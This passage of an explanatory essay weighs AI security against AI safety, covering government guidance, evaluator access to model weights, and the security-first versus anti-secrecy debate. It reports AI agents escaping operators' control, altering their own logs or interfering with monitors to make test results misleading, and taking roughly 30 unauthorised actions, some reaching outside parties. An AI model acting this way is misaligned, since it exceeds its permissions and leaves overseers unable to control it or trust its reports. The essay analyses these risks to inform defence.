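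The 2025 change made more difference. The centre now compares American models with foreign ones and checks the foreign ones for backdoors. It has assessed Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It is also supposed to oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Its remit is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which could lead it to neglect dangers that researchers expect but haven't yet observed.

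Some of the older work has continued, though. The American and British institutes tested a model together before its release when both had "Safety" in their names, and NIST has since announced another joint project under the later names. The October guidance, which came partly from CAISSI, covers agents that escape their operators' control, a long-standing concern of safety researchers. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the guidance draws on the centre's experience of testing leading models. Companies had reported real incidents by then, which made it easy to call the risk demonstrable.

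### How each field helps the other

Safety measures depend on security, because a thief could strip the safeguards from a stolen model or use one that its developer had withheld. Business Today mentions that OpenAI cancelled a launch over safety concerns in September 2026. Cancelling a launch protects the public only while nobody else has a copy of the model.

Safety tests also depend on security. A favourable result applies only to the version tested, so it can't be relied on if somebody alters the model afterwards. An agent that can change its own logs or interfere with its monitor could also make its test results misleading. The October guidance therefore advises operators to keep logs and monitors out of agents' reach.

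Safety research can also help security by reducing the number of potential attackers. A model that reliably refuses to write malicious software is less useful to a criminal, and an agent that stays within its limits is less likely to become an insider threat. This becomes more important as companies let agents write code and manage computers, because those jobs may require wide access.

### How they get in each other's way

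Strict security can keep out the people who check a model's safety. From SL3 upwards, even a company's own researchers lose direct access to the weights, and outside evaluators may find access even harder to get. Evaluators who can only send the model ordinary questions may miss behaviour that they could have found with access to its reasoning steps or weights.

Companies have reason to be careful with outside evaluators. Each one gives attackers another possible way in, and a partner's mistake can cause an incident even when the developer's own security is excellent. Attackers stole an access key from METR, and Anthropic's models reached real companies through an internet connection in an outside tester's environment. Irregular later traced the incidents its customers had publicly disclosed to a single fault in one test scenario.

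A company can ease the conflict by bringing evaluators into its secure environment instead of sending the model out. It could provide approved tools for examining the weights, let evaluators request new tools, and check their results for secrets before publication. This would take time, and the evaluators would need some guarantee that the company couldn't suppress an embarrassing finding by calling it secret. The October guidance recommends both strict limits on access and independent outside auditors, so the three agencies behind it evidently think a company can have both.

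Security can also give a developer more time, but it doesn't ensure that the developer uses that time well. Suppose a developer is ten months ahead of its nearest rival and prevents a theft that would have erased the lead. It could spend four months on extra safety tests and still release its model six months before the rival. Or it could spend all ten months building a more powerful model. Investors may well prefer the second choice, and a developer could make it while meeting every security benchmark.

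### Which should come first?

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, made one of the best-known arguments for putting security first. He feared that China might steal a model capable of automating AI research just before that research accelerated. The theft would erase the American lead and leave no margin for making the next systems safe. The experts in *AI Security Priorities* ranked a national strategy to deter states from theft and sabotage as the most important security project, but the ranking doesn't show that they would put security above safety research, because it compared only security projects.

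Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest on timing, because a developer can retrain a badly behaved model that it still controls but can't recover stolen weights. The argument is weaker where it assumes that the leading developer will use its lead for safety.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, worries about the opposite danger, too much secrecy. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he argued that secrecy would leave the problem of controlling very advanced AI to a small group inside one company, because outside experts who might have spotted the group's mistakes wouldn't know about the project. A company could address much of this concern by publishing what its models can do and how it tests them, without revealing its weights or training methods. The objection is harder to answer if the company also hides how capable its best model is.

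When the British government's AI institute changed its name, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, was concerned that its new remit excluded bias. He feared that a narrower approach would neglect other harms to people and society. For example, a biased system for assessing job applicants can do harm even if nobody attacks it and it never exceeds its permissions, so better security and tests for rogue agents would not help.

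The public record gives some support to people who fear that safety is being neglected. As of December 2025, no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed, whereas four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, by the TechRadar author's count. About half of these cases reached an outside party. The comparison is not a fair one, however, because spies try to leave no trace, while these agents were working in tests that produced detailed logs. Still, the record suggests that companies should first adopt defences that work against both theft and unauthorised actions by agents, such as limits on outgoing data, narrow permissions for agents and logs that no agent can alter.
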